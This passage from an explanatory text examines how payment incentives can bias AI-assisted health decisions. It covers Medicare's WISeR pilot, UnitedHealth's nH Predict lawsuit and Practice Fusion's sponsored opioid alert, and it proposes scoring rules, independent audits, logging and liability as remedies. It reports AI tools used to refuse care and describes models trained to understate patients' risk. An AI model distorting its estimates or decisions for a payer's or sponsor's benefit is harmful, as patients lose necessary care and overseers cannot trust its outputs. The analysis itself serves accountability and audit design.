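The clearest financial incentive to refuse care is in a US government programme. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. If a company refuses a request, Medicare won't pay for the treatment unless the doctor succeeds with a new request or an appeal. Doctors can treat first and claim afterwards, but the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

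CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out what a company earns for each refusal that stands:

payment = average spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare's contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest. If a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the discount is 10%, a company earns $225 for a refusal at the 100% multiplier and $202.50 at the 90% multiplier. It earns nothing for an approval.

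The pilot's companies get a share of the spending they avert. Medicare's ordinary contractors have no such stake. *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes that Medicare pays them for the cost of reviewing claims.

CMS argues that the scheme discourages wrongful refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a licensed clinician must review each refusal, that CMS audits decisions, and that a company loses its payment if a refusal is overturned. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review but can earn only one payment for each treatment a patient requests.

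These safeguards reduce the incentive but don't reverse it. Suppose that each new review costs the company $50 and that doctors resubmit only the requests they will win. A company that cared only about its fees would gain from refusing a $225 case if fewer than 82% of its refusals were overturned. The stronger deterrent is CMS's power to withhold all payment from a company that performs poorly, or remove it from the pilot.

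Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that after the pilot began, use of steroid injections in the six states was 15% lower than expected from trends elsewhere, and use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop also doesn't measure refusals, because some doctors may have stopped requesting authorization.

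The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for government records on the companies. EFF (2026) reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these treatments because it considered them prone to waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a March letter in which CMS itself told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The letters to the companies don't establish that any patient lost necessary care.

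Delay may have done more harm than refusal. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. Some of the disorder worked against the companies' financial interests. Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, though it could earn nothing from those approvals.

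The companies decide whether a request meets Medicare's coverage criteria. None of this evidence concerns a probability, and the public doesn't know whether the companies' software estimates anything when it assesses a request. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, quotes the health economist Jeff Marr, who calls the system "a complete black box". Knowles also reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, was refused a steroid injection three times and said he then learned that AI had made the decision. CMS's rules require a clinician to review each refusal, but a review can be a formality.

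The incentive could soon apply to diagnosis. According to EFF, a June 2025 planning document lists MRI scans and cancer treatment among services that CMS might add. A company that earned a quarter of the price of every MRI it prevented would have a direct interest in low estimates of the chance that a scan would find something.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, has a tool called nH Predict that compares patients with a database of six million others and predicts how much care they will need after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit that Payerchin reported on in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* in November 2023, the families of two dead patients allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to decide when to stop paying for care. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. The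 insurer ended his coverage about two months later, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for nearly a year.

UnitedHealth denies the claims. It told Payerchin that the tool isn't used to make coverage decisions and only helps inform families and carers about what a patient may need.

The complaint's best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appeals that patients won, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Of 100,000 refusals, about 200 would lead to an appeal and 180 would be reversed. The other 99,800 could all be right or all be wrong. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate is probably below 90%, but the appeals can't show by how much. (The missing information is another instance of selective labels.)

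In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the families continue with breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) reports that the case has since forced the company to hand over internal information, which could show whether anyone adjusted the predictions to save money. So far the dispute is about how an insurer used forecasts of days of care, and no court has found that the forecasts were wrong or that UnitedHealth trained the tool to make them low.

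Insurers' motives are easier to document than their models. CEPR's *Expose the Heist*, an advocacy commentary, cites Senate findings about CVS, which also sells Medicare plans. In a March 2022 meeting, the company concluded that requiring fewer authorisations would cause losses "too large to move forward". That conclusion supports the claim that authorisation rules protect profits, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a prediction.

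### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software, admitted that it had let a sponsor's money shape the alerts that doctors saw during appointments. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US criminal and civil investigations, and admitted to seeking nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert that would increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. The manufacturer's marketing staff helped to design the alert. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

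The settlement also covered alerts that other drug companies had sponsored, but those claims remain allegations except for what Practice Fusion admitted. The opioid alert, which ran from 2016 to 2019, prompted doctors to consider treatment. It gave no probability, and it encouraged doctors to act when they should have held back. It is still the best evidence that a buyer can pay for a distortion and that doctors may not notice.

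No documented case shows that anyone trained a model to give low estimates so that its users could escape blame. Practice Fusion's alert encouraged doctors to act, nH Predict forecasts how much care a patient needs, and the Medicare companies issue decisions rather than estimates. The lack of documented cases is not very reassuring, because developers rarely publish the penalties they use in training, and an unexplained low estimate looks the same whether it came from malice, a convenient training label or a patient who really was safe.

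### Remedies

The simplest technical remedy is to train models on proper scoring rules, which now works for language models too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, rewarding correct answers and subtracting a Brier penalty based on the model's stated confidence. On one set of questions, the ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model was rating its confidence in its own answers, so using the method to calibrate estimates of heart attack risk would require outcome data from patients.

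The choice of scoring rule also matters for low estimates. The Brier score penalizes reporting 0.2% for a true risk of 2% no more than reporting 48.2% for a true risk of 50%. Log loss penalizes the same low estimate about as much as reporting 38% for a true risk of 50%. Log loss is therefore the better choice when doctors will use a model to rule out danger, although neither rule can correct a misleading label.

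No one can move the cut-off to exclude an embarrassing case if the outcome, the period, the cut-off and the acceptable rate of misses are fixed in advance, as the 20% margin was in the MASAI trial. But this does not protect against a model that underestimates every patient's risk, because more patients will then fall below the cut-off.

An outside audit can find that error without access to the model's code. Suppose an auditor follows 500 patients to whom a model gave a risk of 0.2%. About one will have the condition if the estimates are right, and about ten will if the developer used a weight of 10. If the auditor treats five or more cases as a failure, the audit will catch the distorted model 97% of the time and wrongly fail an accurate one less than 1% of the time. Subtle distortions are much harder to catch. The auditor would need to follow roughly 8,000 patients given a risk of 0.1%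 to have an 80% chance of detecting that their real risk is 0.2%, a difference large enough to reverse the decision about the blood test.

The auditor should have no stake in the result. CMS audits the companies in its pilot, but it also saves money when they refuse care. Its audits compare refusals with Medicare's coverage criteria, so an auditor could judge every refusal correct even if patients were harmed. In a better audit, someone other than the vendor or the payer would choose the auditor, who would follow a random sample of refused patients and record what happened to them.

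Auditors and courts also need records. A useful log for a language model includes the details that belong in a doctor's notes, plus the model's settings and the full prompt, including hidden instructions. An expert could then run the same patient's case again without the line that asked for an insurer's view. When companies check a claim before payment, the pilot's rules require them to send their review logs to Medicare's contractors afterward. Companies must also keep documents that support their decisions in case of an appeal. An investigator would also need the training records, because a log of decisions won't reveal a distorted training penalty.

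Making vendors liable changes their incentive. In the Medicare pilot, a company whose refusal is overturned loses its fee and pays for another review, but it doesn't compensate the patient for pain. If only one in ten wrongful refusals is overturned, and the company earns $225 from each of the other nine, it profits overall unless it loses at least $2,025 on the one that is overturned. Liability for the patient's injury could easily exceed that amount, which is an argument for the part of the AMA's proposal that makes vendors responsible.

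Too much liability for misses would give developers a reason to inflate their estimates, and patients would then undergo needless tests. Paying vendors the same amount whatever their estimates could remove the incentive to estimate too high or too low. Medicare already pays its ordinary contractors this way, and it could pay the companies in the pilot for their reviews whether they approve or refuse.
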